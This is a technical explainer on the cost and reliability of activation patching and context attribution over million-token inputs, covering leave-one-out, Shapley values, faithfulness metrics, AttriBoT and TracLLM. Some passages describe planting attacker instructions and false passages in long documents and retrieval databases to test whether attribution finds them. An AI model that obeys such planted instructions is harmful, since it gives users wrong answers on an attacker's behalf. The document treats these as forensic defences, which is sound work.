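# Activation Patching and Context Attribution on Million-Token Inputs: Methods, Costs and Reliability

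## What activation patching and context attribution do, and what a long input adds to their cost

Activation patching and context attribution are methods for finding out what caused a language model to produce a particular output. In both, an investigator changes one thing, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. In activation patching, the investigator changes some of the numbers the model computes internally on the way to an answer. In context attribution, the investigator changes the input text, usually by deleting a sentence or a document.

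Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers specify how a language model learns but not what it learns. They use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. Activation patching is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to close this gap by studying the mechanisms inside the network.

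White-box optimism is the view that developers' ability to read and change a model's weights, activations and gradients (white-box access) makes aligning AI easier than pessimists expect. How useful this access is depends partly on how much computation it takes to use, because the exact forms of activation patching and context attribution need one run of the model for each thing they test, and inputs can now be a million tokens long.

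### What happens when a language model runs

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Four tokens make about three words of ordinary English. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The model writes a reply one token at a time, so the probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Researchers take the logarithm of this product, called the log-probability, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

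Most models have a few dozen layers between the input and the logits. Each layer computes a vector of several thousand numbers for every token position, and the vector at one layer and one position is called an activation. Layers contain neurons, which process each position separately, and attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones. At each position, a head gives every earlier token a weight and adds up information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. The table of these weights, with one entry per pair of tokens, is the head's attention pattern.

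An attention head computes a query for the current position and a key for each earlier token. The better the two match, the larger that token's weight. A third vector, the value, holds the information the head passes on. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so software can store them in a KV cache and reuse them when another input begins with the same text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page reflects the saving, listing $10 per million tokens of fresh input and $1 per million tokens from the cache. Any change to the text makes the cache unusable after that point, so methods that alter the input can reuse only the part before the change.

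A forward pass runs the model once over an input. A backward pass works through the same calculation in reverse to compute gradients, which measure how fast one chosen output number would change in response to a small change in each activation or weight. A backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass, or somewhat more.

### Swapping one activation

A model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find where in the model that fact comes from, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a second prompt that changes only the landmark, "The Louvre is in". The investigator runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replaces the activation at one chosen layer and position with the saved one, and lets the run continue. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried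 information about which landmark the sentence was about.

The usual yardstick is a logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris"; *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) defines the patching effect in the same way, as the change in the gap between the correct and the incorrect answer. Suppose the difference is +4 on the clean Colosseum prompt and −4 on the Louvre prompt, and that swapping the activation at layer 10 above the last token of "Colosseum" brings the clean run down to −1. The effect of that patch is −1 − 4 = −5, out of a possible −8. In general:

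effect of a patch = (metric on the clean prompt with the swap) − (metric on the clean prompt without it)

Activation patching can only find components that respond differently to the two prompts, so the choice of contrasting prompt limits the results. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate where the model represents the language of the prompt, but not the components that recall landmarks.

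Copying an activation from the contrasting run into the clean one, as above, is called noising and tests whether the activation is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies from the clean run into the contrasting one and tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give different results. If a component needs two inputs at once, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one when both are corrupted has no effect.

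Each test swaps one activation. *PatchLens* (2026) counts three forward passes for a single test, one for each prompt and one with the patch. The first two can be reused for every later test on the same pair, so each further activation adds one pass. If the input has T tokens and the investigator wants to test N model components at each position, a full sweep takes N × T + 2 forward passes. N is perhaps 60 with one activation per layer, but it runs to millions with single neurons. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of only 1,024 tokens. Its definition of a component's contribution also requires averaging over many prompt pairs, which multiplies the number of passes again.

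Kramár and colleagues compare methods by the number of forward passes each one needs, and the same measure works for any method on any input. A pass-equivalent is the compute needed for one forward pass over the whole input. Whether a sweep is feasible depends on how many pass-equivalents it needs and how much compute each one takes.

### Removing one piece of the text

Context attribution identifies which parts of the input led to a model's answer. Suppose a user gives a model twenty documents and asks when a town's new bridge opened, and the model gives a date. The investigator deletes document 7, keeps the wording of the answer fixed, and computes the probability the model now assigns to it. If the log-probability falls from −0.5 to −6.5, the answer has become about 400 times less likely (e⁶ ≈ 403), so document 7 mattered a great deal. If deleting document 12 instead lowers it only from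 −0.5 to −0.6, document 12 hardly mattered.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, gave the problem its name and a formal statement. They divide the context into sources s₁ to sₙ, which may be documents, paragraphs, sentences or even words, and a context attribution method assigns each source a score for its importance to the response. The deletion test in the bridge example gives the leave-one-out effect:

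effect of source i = log p(response | full context, question) − log p(response | context without sᵢ, question)

The log-probability of an M-token response is the sum of M terms, one for each token given everything before it. Because the response already exists, one forward pass over the context, question and response gives all M terms. Scoring all n sources therefore takes n + 1 passes.

In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Two sentences account for most of the response, and the effect of removing both is close to the sum of their separate effects. Finding them by leave-one-out would take 99 passes over a short text, which is manageable. But the researchers warn that the method may take a prohibitive amount of computation, because the number of sources grows with the length of the context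 if the size of each source is fixed. A million tokens make 1,000 sources if each is a document of 1,000 tokens, and 40,000 if each is a sentence of 25.

### From a dozen tokens to a million

Inputs of that length are now common. A model's context window is the most text it can take in and write at once. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of a million tokens for all four of its current models, from Claude Fable 5.2 down to Haiku 5.5. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra 1,050,000 tokens. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the same window, of which input can fill 922,000 tokens, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* listing. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, longer than *War and Peace*. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) announced a window of 4 million tokens on December 2. Mirendil (2026) says its model Fern has a window of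 up to 10 million tokens, enough for days of an agent's work.

A model that accepts a million tokens may not use them well. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. The models' overall scores, which average performance across input lengths, were on average 24.3% lower when the lengths ran up to a million tokens than when they stopped at 128,000. The drop ranged from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning, and was largest on retrieval and question answering. Labs have since replaced several of these models, so the figures may be out of date for the newest ones. It is still worth checking where an answer drawn from a very long input came from, since the model may well have missed the relevant passage.

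The methods for checking were developed on much shorter texts. One standard test sentence, "The Colosseum is in", has about half a dozen tokens, and another, about John, Mary and a bottle of milk, has fourteen words. In *Stream*, Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) observe that many recent studies explicitly leave contexts of more than 100 tokens to future work. A current context window of a million tokens is ten thousand times that length.

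The number of passes grows in proportion to the input's length, because each extra token is another position to patch. In a model with 60 layers, patching one activation per layer at every position takes about 360 passes for a six-token prompt and about 60 million for a million-token prompt.

Each run also takes more computation. In a model of width d (the length of an activation) with conventional proportions, each layer does about 24d² additions and multiplications per token, not counting attention to earlier tokens. That attention adds about 4d for each earlier token, or 2Td on average in an input of T tokens. The two amounts are equal when T = 12d, about 49,000 tokens for a width of 4,096, and attention accounts for most of the arithmetic in longer inputs. Going from 100,000 tokens to a million therefore multiplies the arithmetic of one pass by about 70, rather than 10.

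Sparse attention, which computes only a selection of the token pairs, removes much of this second effect. Subquadratic reports that Savant returns its first token after 10.28 seconds on a million tokens and after 45 seconds on 4 million, so its time grows almost in proportion to length. Sparse attention does not reduce the number of passes, however. At ten seconds each, run one after another, the 60 million passes of the layer-by-position sweep would take nearly twenty years, and leave-one-out over 40,000 sentences would take almost five days. An investigator can spread the passes over many machines, but still has to pay for every pass.

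Long inputs also make it hard to find a contrasting prompt. A sweep over positions needs two prompts that line up token for token, so even with landmarks the investigator may have to pick names with the same number of tokens. A trajectory, the full record of an agent's run with its instructions, reasoning, tool calls and tool results, is much harder to match everywhere except in the one respect under study.

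Finally, a longer input needs more memory. The attention pattern has T² entries, while everything else on the list grows in proportion to T. The figures below assume two bytes per number. The attention rows are based on Google's small open model Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers of 8 heads according to Rosser and colleagues. The other rows assume a model with 60 layers and a width of 4,096.

| What the investigator stores | Growth | 100,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
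|---|---|---|---|
| One attention pattern | T² | 20 GB | 2 TB |
| All 272 attention patterns | T² | 5.4 TB | 544 TB |
| One activation per layer and position | T | 49 GB | 0.49 TB |
| KV cache, if every head keeps its own keys and values | T | 98 GB | 0.98 TB |

(Rosser and colleagues give 3.84 TB for all the patterns at 100,000 tokens, but 272 patterns of 20 GB each come to 5.4 TB.) A single data-centre GPU holds no more than a few hundred gigabytes, so it cannot fit even one head's pattern at a million tokens. Models can run at this length only because their attention code never stores the whole pattern. Routines such as FlashAttention compute it block by block and discard each block after use. An analysis that would normally read the pattern must do without it or rebuild a small part of it, as Stream does.

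Storing the activations is more manageable. Many models shrink the KV cache by letting several heads share keys and values, and an investigator who patches one position at a time can keep the saved run on disk and load what each test needs. Half a terabyte becomes an obstacle for methods that need all the activations together, such as attribution patching. This method avoids the 60 million runs by estimating the effects of all N × T patches from two forward passes and one backward pass. However, the backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass to be available, unless the software spends extra time recomputing them.

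## What it means for part of the input to cause an output

The leave-one-out effect is measured by removing one source at a time. It is just as reasonable to remove several sources together, average over many different removals, or replace a source with other text. On some inputs these comparisons give very different answers. Each fast method estimates the result of one of them, so its estimate can be accurate and still miss what caused an output.

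### Four ways to measure a source's effect

Let v(S) be the log-probability that the model assigns to a fixed response when the context contains only the sources in the set S. The question stays in place throughout. Let N be the set of all n sources. Then:

- leave-one-out effect of source i = v(N) − v(N without i)
- group effect of the sources in G = v(N) − v(N without G)
- Shapley value of source i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)], summed over every set S that leaves out i
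- replacement effect of source i = v(N) − v(N with other text in place of i)

Suppose the sources are added one at a time to an empty context. The Shapley value of source i is the average rise in v when i is added, taken over all possible orders. The values of all the sources add up to the effect of removing the whole context. Even 20 sources have about a million subsets, so researchers usually sample random orders. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou et al., 2025) reports that the estimates are poor with few samples and take a great deal of computation with many.

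The bridge example shows how much the quantities can differ. Suppose two documents are relevant to the opening date and the model responds "3 May". The log-probabilities below are invented, and documents that have no effect would not change any figure.

| | v, both | v, first only | v, second only | v, neither | Leave-one-out effects | Group effect | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
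| Each gives the date | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −6.5 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 6.0 | 3.0 and 3.0 |
| The date follows only from both | −0.5 | −6.5 | −6.5 | −6.5 | 6.0 and 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 and 3.0 |
| Second gives a different date | −0.5 | −0.1 | −8.5 | −6.5 | 8.0 and −0.4 | 6.0 | 7.2 and −1.2 |

When both documents give the date, removing either one has little effect because the other remains. Someone looking only at leave-one-out effects would conclude that the model used neither. Wang and colleagues give a security example in which the context contains a genuine sentence with a television series' release date and an attacker's instruction to output that same date. Removing either one leaves the other to produce the answer, so the attacker's instruction gets a score close to zero.

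In the second row, one document might say that the bridge opened the day after the regatta, and the other that the regatta was on 2 May. Removing either document has the same effect as removing both, so the two leave-one-out effects add up to twice the group effect. Scoring each source alone, with no other context, has the opposite problem. It credits both copies of a repeated fact but gives zero to each of two facts that the model needs together. Wang and colleagues give the example of "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie", which are both needed to show that Alice is taller than Charlie.

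The Shapley value is 3.0 for all four documents in the first two rows. It therefore never misses a repeated fact, but it does not show whether each document was sufficient alone or both were necessary. An investigator also needs the leave-one-out or group effects to tell these cases apart.

The third row has a source that contradicts the answer, perhaps an old press release announcing 12 March. Removing it makes "3 May" more likely, so its effect is negative. Scores based on attention weights or on the size of a gradient are never negative, so they cannot show this. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case, using a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The prompt adds that pulling the lever may cause strain because the reader has not yet stretched. Llama 3.2 3B correctly answered that one should not pull the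 lever in only 11.8% of 1,000 attempts. Many words in the sentence about stretching had negative scores, and deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though the sentence should have made the right answer more obvious.

Sources interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. For two sources:

interaction = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

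This gives an interaction of −5.8 for the repeated fact (redundancy) and +6.0 for the two facts needed together (synergy). The two leave-one-out effects always add up to the group effect plus the interaction. In the first row, 0.1 + 0.1 = 6.0 − 5.8.

### The same response, or a new one

All of these quantities score a response that the model has already written. The alternative is to remove the source, let the model answer again and compare the answers. Scoring a fixed response takes less compute and involves no randomness, but it does not show what the model would have written instead. A log-probability of −6.5 means the model has about a 0.15% chance of writing exactly "3 May". It might now give a different date, say that it does not know, or write "May 3rd". Wording affects the score more in longer responses. If an answer borrows its phrasing from one document, deleting that document can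 lower the log-probability a lot even though the model would still report the same facts.

The fixed response can also supply evidence. To attribute one statement within a response, Cohen-Wang and colleagues score that statement given the context, the question and the response up to that point. Suppose the response first gives the opening date and later says that the bridge had been open for two months by July. Removing the document that supplied the date has little effect on the later sentence's score, because the date is still in the earlier part of the response. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores the full response in one sum, including any reasoning before the answer, so the score still includes the sentence where the date first appears.

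Generating a fresh answer after each removal avoids both problems, but answers vary from run to run, so the investigator needs several for each removal and a way to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. For an agent, the investigator also has to re-run everything after the change, including tool calls.

### Why long inputs repeat themselves

Redundancy is often a minor problem in short contexts, where most facts appear only once, but it becomes more common as contexts grow. Suppose each source independently has a 1 in 500 chance of containing a particular fact. Among 20-source contexts that contain the fact, about 2% contain it in more than one source. Among 1,000-source contexts that contain it, 69% do.

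Repetition is even more likely in an agent's trajectory, because later steps can copy information from earlier ones. An agent might read a port number in a configuration file at step 3, mention it in its reasoning at step 4, write it into a script at step 9, see it in the script's output at step 10 and copy it into a summary at step 40. Deleting step 3 while keeping the rest of the trajectory fixed leaves four copies that the model can use in its final answer. The leave-one-out effect of step 3 is therefore close to zero, even though those copies exist only because of it. This effect measures only the direct influence of step 3 on the answer, not its influence through later steps.

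Scores for single sources become less useful as the number of copies grows. Suppose the input contains ten copies of a fact, any one copy is enough for the full effect, and removing all ten has an effect of 6.0. Each copy has a leave-one-out effect of zero. Its Shapley value is 0.6, because it comes first among the copies in a tenth of all orders. Its Banzhaf value, which is its average effect when a coin flip decides whether to keep each of the other sources, is about 0.01, because the copy matters only when the other nine are all missing. Deleting a random half of the sources would leave at least one copy in place 99.9% of the time.

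Wang and colleagues try to limit this dilution by averaging only a source's largest contributions across the sampled orders, for example the top 20%. In the ten-copy case, this would raise each copy's score from 0.6 to 3.0, but the scores would no longer add up to the effect of the whole context.

### What deletion does to the text

Deleting a source removes information from the input, but it also moves every later token to an earlier position and can make the remaining text incoherent. If the next sentence begins "It opened in May", the reader can no longer tell what "it" refers to. In an agent's log, deleting a tool call leaves its result without the request that produced it. When an experiment deletes half of the sources at random, the remaining text may be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. Part of the measured effect may then come from the damage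 to the text rather than from the loss of information.

Deletion can even create new evidence. In an example from Kang and colleagues, hiding "never" in "Her acting never fails to impress" turns praise into criticism. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) described the same problem earlier for image classifiers. They warn in *RISE* that uncovering an oval patch of a photograph on a plain background may lead the classifier to detect a balloon. Deleting whole sentences or documents is less likely to cause this problem than deleting single words.

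Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the tokens and describe this as a design choice. Other researchers replace the hidden text to keep the input the same length. Kang and colleagues use the token for an unknown word, and Liang and colleagues use the token that marks the end of a text. The remaining tokens keep their positions, but a paragraph of such replacements is also unnatural input. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, instead leave the text alone and adjust the attention scores so that the model attends less, or not at all, to the chosen tokens. They note that researchers have not agreed on how to implement this kind of partial removal, and that some versions will lack the smooth behaviour their method relies on.

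Swapping in similar text keeps the input fluent. An investigator could change "3 May" to "3 June" in the only document that gives the date. If the log-probability of the original answer falls from −0.5 to −9.0, the replacement effect is 8.5, compared with 6.0 for deletion. The extra 2.5 arises because the new text supports a different answer. The choice of replacement text therefore determines what the experiment measures, as the choice of the Louvre prompt does in activation patching. Swapping can also expose a repeated fact, because changing one of two copies creates a contradiction, which may lower the log-probability noticeably where deleting the copy would not. But someone has to write a suitable replacement for every source, which is a lot of work on a long input.

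### How much real sources interact

Kang and colleagues measured interactions by hiding random subsets of an input, recording the model's score for its original output each time, and fitting two kinds of formula to the results. A linear formula gives each source one weight and adds up the weights. Their own method, SPEX, also includes terms for combinations of sources, and it finds the important combinations without trying them all. They tested both on new random subsets using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a formula that always predicts the average.

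One of the datasets was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The model was Llama-3.2-3B, and each source was a sentence.

| Sentences in the context | R², best linear method | R², SPEX |
|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| 16–31 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 64–127 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

Interactions matter here, since no set of individual weights predicts the model's behaviour well. The gap is smaller in longer contexts, but this does not prove that interactions matter less there, because SPEX may have missed many combinations. Kang and colleagues used between 16,000 and 31,000 model runs per question, which is enough to cover most possible subsets of a dozen sentences but only a tiny fraction of the subsets of 100. For the longest contexts, SPEX's predictions left more than a third of the variation unexplained. Kernel SHAP, a standard way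 of estimating Shapley values, scored −0.31 on those contexts, worse than guessing the average. Shapley values divide up the total effect of the context and are not meant to predict what happens when half of it is missing.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needed about a tenth as many runs to match SPEX. Its method relies on the finding that when a combination of three sources is among the strongest, the pairs within it usually are too. Across 20 movie reviews and 20 image-captioning examples, more than 80% of the combinations formed by dropping one member from one of the strongest were also among the strongest. The individual scores in this analysis are averages over random subsets, so the pattern doesn't justify ignoring sources with weak leave-one-out effects. One of two copies of a fact scores well on such an average but has a leave-one-out effect near zero.

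Effects can add up much better when most of the context is kept. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, found a correlation of 0.97 between the effect of removing a whole HotpotQA paragraph and the sum of the leave-one-out effects of its sentences. However, removing one paragraph is a much smaller change than hiding half of the context, and sentences within one encyclopaedia paragraph rarely repeat each other, unlike the lines of an agent's log.

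### Testing whether attribution scores are right

Faithfulness is how well attribution scores predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model. R² is one measure of it. The simplest alternative is the top-k log-probability drop, in which the investigator removes the k highest-scoring sources together:

top-k drop = v(N) − v(N without the k highest-scoring sources)

A small k hides redundancy. For k = 1, exact leave-one-out scores give the largest possible drop by definition, even when the top-scoring source isn't what mattered. Suppose removing either of two copies of a fact causes a drop of 0.1, removing both causes a drop of 6.0, and removing an unrelated source that influenced the phrasing causes a drop of 0.3. With k = 1, a method does best on the test by choosing the phrasing source. With k = 2, leave-one-out scores pick that source and one copy, for a drop of about 0.4 instead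 of 6.0.

A deletion curve continues until nothing is left. Liang and colleagues mask the sources in 20 steps, starting with the highest-scoring, and rescore the response after each step. They rescale the result so that it begins at 1 with the full input and ends at 0 when everything is masked. The area under the curve after K steps is

area = (1/K) × (½z₀ + z₁ + … + z₍K−1₎ + ½z_K)

where z₀ to z_K are the heights of the curve. With four steps, heights of 1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 give an area of 0.21, while heights of 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0 give 0.60. The lower figure is better, because the method removed the important text early. Researchers call this area the RISE score, after the paper by Petsiuk and colleagues, who used the name for their attribution method.

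RISE depends only on the order in which a method ranks the sources. Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) also depends on the sizes of the attribution scores, as *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) explains. At each step, MAS compares the share of the total attribution still in the text with the share of the response's score that remains, and adds a penalty if they differ. A method that gave four sources equal attribution scores would do badly on MAS if removing the first source cut the response's score by 80%.

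Both curves use heavily masked inputs, so they have the same problems as deletion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to the reverse test, which adds pieces to a blank input, because deletion at least starts near the original. It also finds that deletion favours methods that concentrate their scores on a few places. Common ways of computing MAS also discard evidence about opposing sources. Liang and colleagues set negative scores to zero, and *FRInGe* (2026), which tests image classifiers, replaces the deletion curve with its running minimum, which erases any rise that follows when an opposing piece is removed.

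Researchers can measure recall of planted evidence without deleting any text. They hide known facts in a long text, ask about them and check whether the attribution method ranks them highly. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measure the fraction of key input tokens that appear in the top 10% of the ranking. This works well if the model could only have found the answer in the planted text. With ordinary documents, the model may have relied on its memory or on an unexpected clue, and the test then marks a correct attribution as wrong. If each planted fact appears only once, the test also doesn't measure how the method handles repeated evidence. For HotpotQA, Kang and colleagues compared the interactions SPEX found with the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that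 the annotations are a flat list, which cannot confirm that the model combined the facts in the way SPEX describes.

Methods can rank differently on recall and on deletion curves. In one of Liang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B had to retrieve eight keys from a long text. DeltaTrace recovered 13.6% of the planted evidence, and an older method, Information Flow Routes, recovered 1.2%. Yet Information Flow Routes did better on both deletion-curve scores, RISE (0.37 against 0.43, where lower is better) and MAS.

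The remaining tests measure agreement in ranking. Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove random sets of sources, predict each result by adding up the scores of the remaining sources, and compute the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities. They call this correlation the linear datamodeling score. Adding up scores relies on the assumption that sources do not interact, and random removals seldom eliminate every copy of a repeated fact.

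Liu and colleagues compare faster methods with exact leave-one-out effects. They run a statistical test to find the sources whose exact effects are unusually large, then use average precision to measure how near the top a faster method ranks them. If two sources matter and the method ranks them first and third, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, and the average is 0.83. A method with a perfect score reproduces leave-one-out, including its near-zero scores for repeated facts. The check requires the same heavy computation that the faster method is meant to avoid, so researchers can run it mainly on short inputs.

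## Removing parts of the context one at a time

Exact leave-one-out attribution is a loop that deletes each source in turn and scores the response again. With n sources it takes n + 1 passes, or n if the investigator saved the score for the full context when the model wrote the response. Suppose each source has t tokens and the question and response are short enough to ignore. Each of the n passes then covers n − 1 sources, so

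cost = n(n − 1)t token-evaluations

where one token-evaluation is the work of running one token through the model once. Doubling the context roughly quadruples the cost, because there are twice as many passes and each is twice as long. A million tokens in 2,000 sources of 500 tokens costs 2,000 × 1,999 × 500, or about 2 billion token-evaluations. That is roughly 2,000 pass-equivalents, and at ten seconds a pass it takes five and a half hours to explain one response.

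Liu and colleagues released AttriBoT in November 2024 and presented it at ICLR in 2025. It combines four ways to reduce the computation that leave-one-out attribution requires. All four approximate the leave-one-out effect, so none corrects its near-zero scores for repeated facts.

### Four savings

Reusing the KV cache is the safest way to reduce the computation. When source 1,500 is deleted, the model can reload the keys and values of the first 1,499 sources and compute only the rest. The computation ranges from almost none for the last source to nearly a full pass for the first. The average is half a pass, which brings the total down to n(n − 1)t / 2, or 1 billion token-evaluations in the example. Reusing the cache requires no assumptions about the model's behaviour and is lossless apart from rounding errors. Liu and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.6.

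Scoring groups before their members saves far more. The investigator removes whole groups of H neighbouring sources, keeps the k groups with the largest effects, discards the rest of the context and runs leave-one-out on the sources that remain. The cost is

(n/H)(n − H)t + kH(kH − 1)t

In the million-token example, with groups of 50 and two groups kept, the steps are:

- The 2,000 sources make 40 groups of 25,000 tokens.
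- Removing each group in turn takes 40 passes of 975,000 tokens, or 39 million token-evaluations.
- The two best groups contain 100 sources, or 50,000 tokens.
- Removing each of those sources in turn takes 100 passes of 49,500 tokens, or 4.95 million.

The total is about 44 million token-evaluations, 45 times fewer than the exact method. At ten seconds a pass, the running time falls from five and a half hours to about seven minutes. The formula leaves out one pass over the shortened context, which supplies the new baseline and adds only 50,000 token-evaluations. If k stays fixed as the context grows, the speedup approaches H.

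This method assumes that a group's effect is close to the sum of its members' effects. The final scores come from the second stage, so they measure each source's effect in a context of 50,000 tokens, not in the million tokens the model originally read.

A third way to reduce compute is to run the loop on a smaller model, called a proxy. The proxy only computes the probability it would assign to the large model's response with and without each source. If the large model has P parameters and the proxy P′, the compute falls to (P′/P) × n(n − 1)t. An 8-billion-parameter proxy for a 70-billion-parameter model reduces compute by a factor of 8.75. This assumes that both models rely on the same sources.

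In proxy pruning, the small proxy model scores every source, and the large model then runs leave-one-out on the m highest-scoring ones. The total compute is (P′/P) × n(n − 1)t + m(m − 1)t, which is little more than the proxy uses alone if m is small. The final scores come from the model under study, but the large model never scores a source that the proxy wrongly leaves out of the top m.

The table applies the formulas to the million-token example, counting a token run through the 8-billion model as 8/70 of a token-evaluation.

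| Method | Token-evaluations | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out | 2.0 billion | 1 |
| KV cache | 1.0 billion | 2 |
| Groups of 50, two kept | 44 million | 45 |
| 8B proxy for a 70B model | 228 million | 8.75 |
| 8B proxy, then 70B on the best 50 sources | 230 million | 8.7 |
| KV cache, groups and 8B proxy together | 2.5 million | about 800 |

The last row multiplies the separate speedups, as Liu and colleagues say one can.

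All these figures assume that computation is proportional to the number of tokens, which leaves out attention's quadratic term. With full attention and a width of 4,096, that term makes the computation for one pass over a million tokens about 21 times the linear estimate. Caching saves the computation for early tokens, which attend to few predecessors, but late tokens must still attend to everything before them, so its speedup at a million tokens is nearer 1.5 than 2. The speedup from grouping rises slightly, from 45 to about 52, because its second stage runs on a short context, where attention takes little computation. The linear estimate is more accurate for models with sparse attention.

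### How well the savings work on 70B-class models

Liu and colleagues tested AttriBoT on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, using about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. They measured average precision against the large model's exact leave-one-out effects. Combining AttriBoT's time-saving techniques made attribution more than 300 times faster, and the rankings stayed closer to the exact ones than those of earlier methods. Attribution could then take a thirtieth of the time the model needed to write the response.

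The separate assumptions also held on HotpotQA. Besides the 0.97 correlation between paragraph and sentence effects, scores from the 8B proxy correlated at 0.94 with those of the 70B model, and scores from a 1B proxy at 0.88. When the 8B model shortlisted ten sentences out of an average of 41, the list included 85% of the sentences that mattered most to the 70B model. Proxies from a different model family, such as Mistral 7B for Llama 70B, did somewhat worse. AttriBoT led the methods that need little compute except on Qwen 72B, where adding up attention weights did unexpectedly well.

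These contexts were short.

| Dataset | Sources per question | Average context |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 41 sentences | 1,249 tokens |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50 sentences | 1,592 tokens |
| QASPER | 38 paragraphs | 4,116 tokens |

To limit the computation needed for exact effects, Liu and colleagues cut SQuAD's Wikipedia articles to ten paragraphs and left out QASPER's scientific papers with 60 or more paragraphs. A HotpotQA paragraph has about four sentences, so the 0.97 applies to groups of about four sentences. A group in the million-token example has 50 sources and 25,000 tokens, about six times the length of an average QASPER context. The tests don't show whether effects still add up in groups of that size.

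Proxies raise a different problem when the two models learned different facts in training. If the large model learned the bridge's opening date and the proxy did not, deleting the document that gives the date will affect only the proxy. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tries to tell these cases apart using leave-one-out scores. It sets negative effects to zero, divides each source's effect by the total, and labels a source as covered by the model's own knowledge if its share is below average. This rule can fail when a fact is repeated. In the earlier case of two copies with effects of 0.1 each and a phrasing source with 0.3, each copy has a fifth of the total, less than the average of a third, so the rule wrongly labels both copies as covered by the model's own knowledge.

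*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) compared five model configurations on agents' actions and found no steady relationship between how closely a proxy matches the original model's behavior and how well it identifies the correct sources. Two small Granite models reproduced the recorded actions much less often than Qwen3.5-9B, the model that had taken them, yet they ranked the correct sources higher with the paper's proposed method. However, outside annotations determined which sources were correct, so a proxy can score well by finding the evidence that should have mattered, even if the acting model relied on something else. An auditor who wants to know why an agent misbehaved needs to find the evidence the model actually relied on.

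### TracLLM's search by halves

AttriBoT groups the sources once. TracLLM, by Wang and colleagues, repeats the grouping until each surviving group is a single source, and it can use scoring methods other than leave-one-out. The investigator chooses K, the number of sources to report. The search then goes as follows:

1. Split the context in half, and keep halving the pieces until there are more than K groups.
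2. Score each group.
3. Keep the K highest-scoring groups and discard the rest.
4. Split each surviving group in half, and return to step 2 until every surviving group is a single source.

With 2,000 sources and K = 5, the search begins with eight groups of 250. It keeps five, splits each in half to make ten groups of 125, and repeats until it reaches single sources in the ninth round. It scores 88 groups in total.

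Wang and colleagues run this search three times, each with a different scoring method. The first measures the probability of the response when the group is the only context. The second applies leave-one-out to groups. The third estimates Shapley values by adding the groups in 20 random orders and averaging only the largest fifth of each group's contributions. They then double the leave-one-out scores, assign a source zero in any search that discarded it, and use its highest score across the three searches as its final score. Taking the maximum means that only one of the methods has to detect a source.

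In the million-token example, the three searches together take about 250 million token-evaluations by the linear count, nearly all of them for the Shapley values. That is more than five times as many as AttriBoT's grouping takes on the same model. Estimating Shapley values directly for all 2,000 sources, with the same 20 orderings, would take about 20 billion.

Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM mainly as a forensic tool. They inserted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer at five random places in long documents, split the text into 100-word passages, and tested whether TracLLM could find the passages responsible for the wrong answer. Average document length ranged from 10,614 to 18,409 words (roughly 14,000 to 25,000 tokens). In separate tests, they planted five false texts per question in a database, from which the system retrieved 50 passages for the model to read. The table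 gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on the longest documents (NarrativeQA) and on one of the database tests (Natural Questions). Precision is the share of the five reported passages that were malicious.

| Method | Precision, long documents | Seconds | Precision, retrieved passages | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.21 | 464 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Each passage alone | 0.95 | 5 | 0.87 | 2 |
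| Shapley, 5 or 10 orders | 0.71 | 1,043 | 0.82 | 152 |
| ContextCite, 500 random subsets | 0.78 | 648 | 0.83 | 180 |
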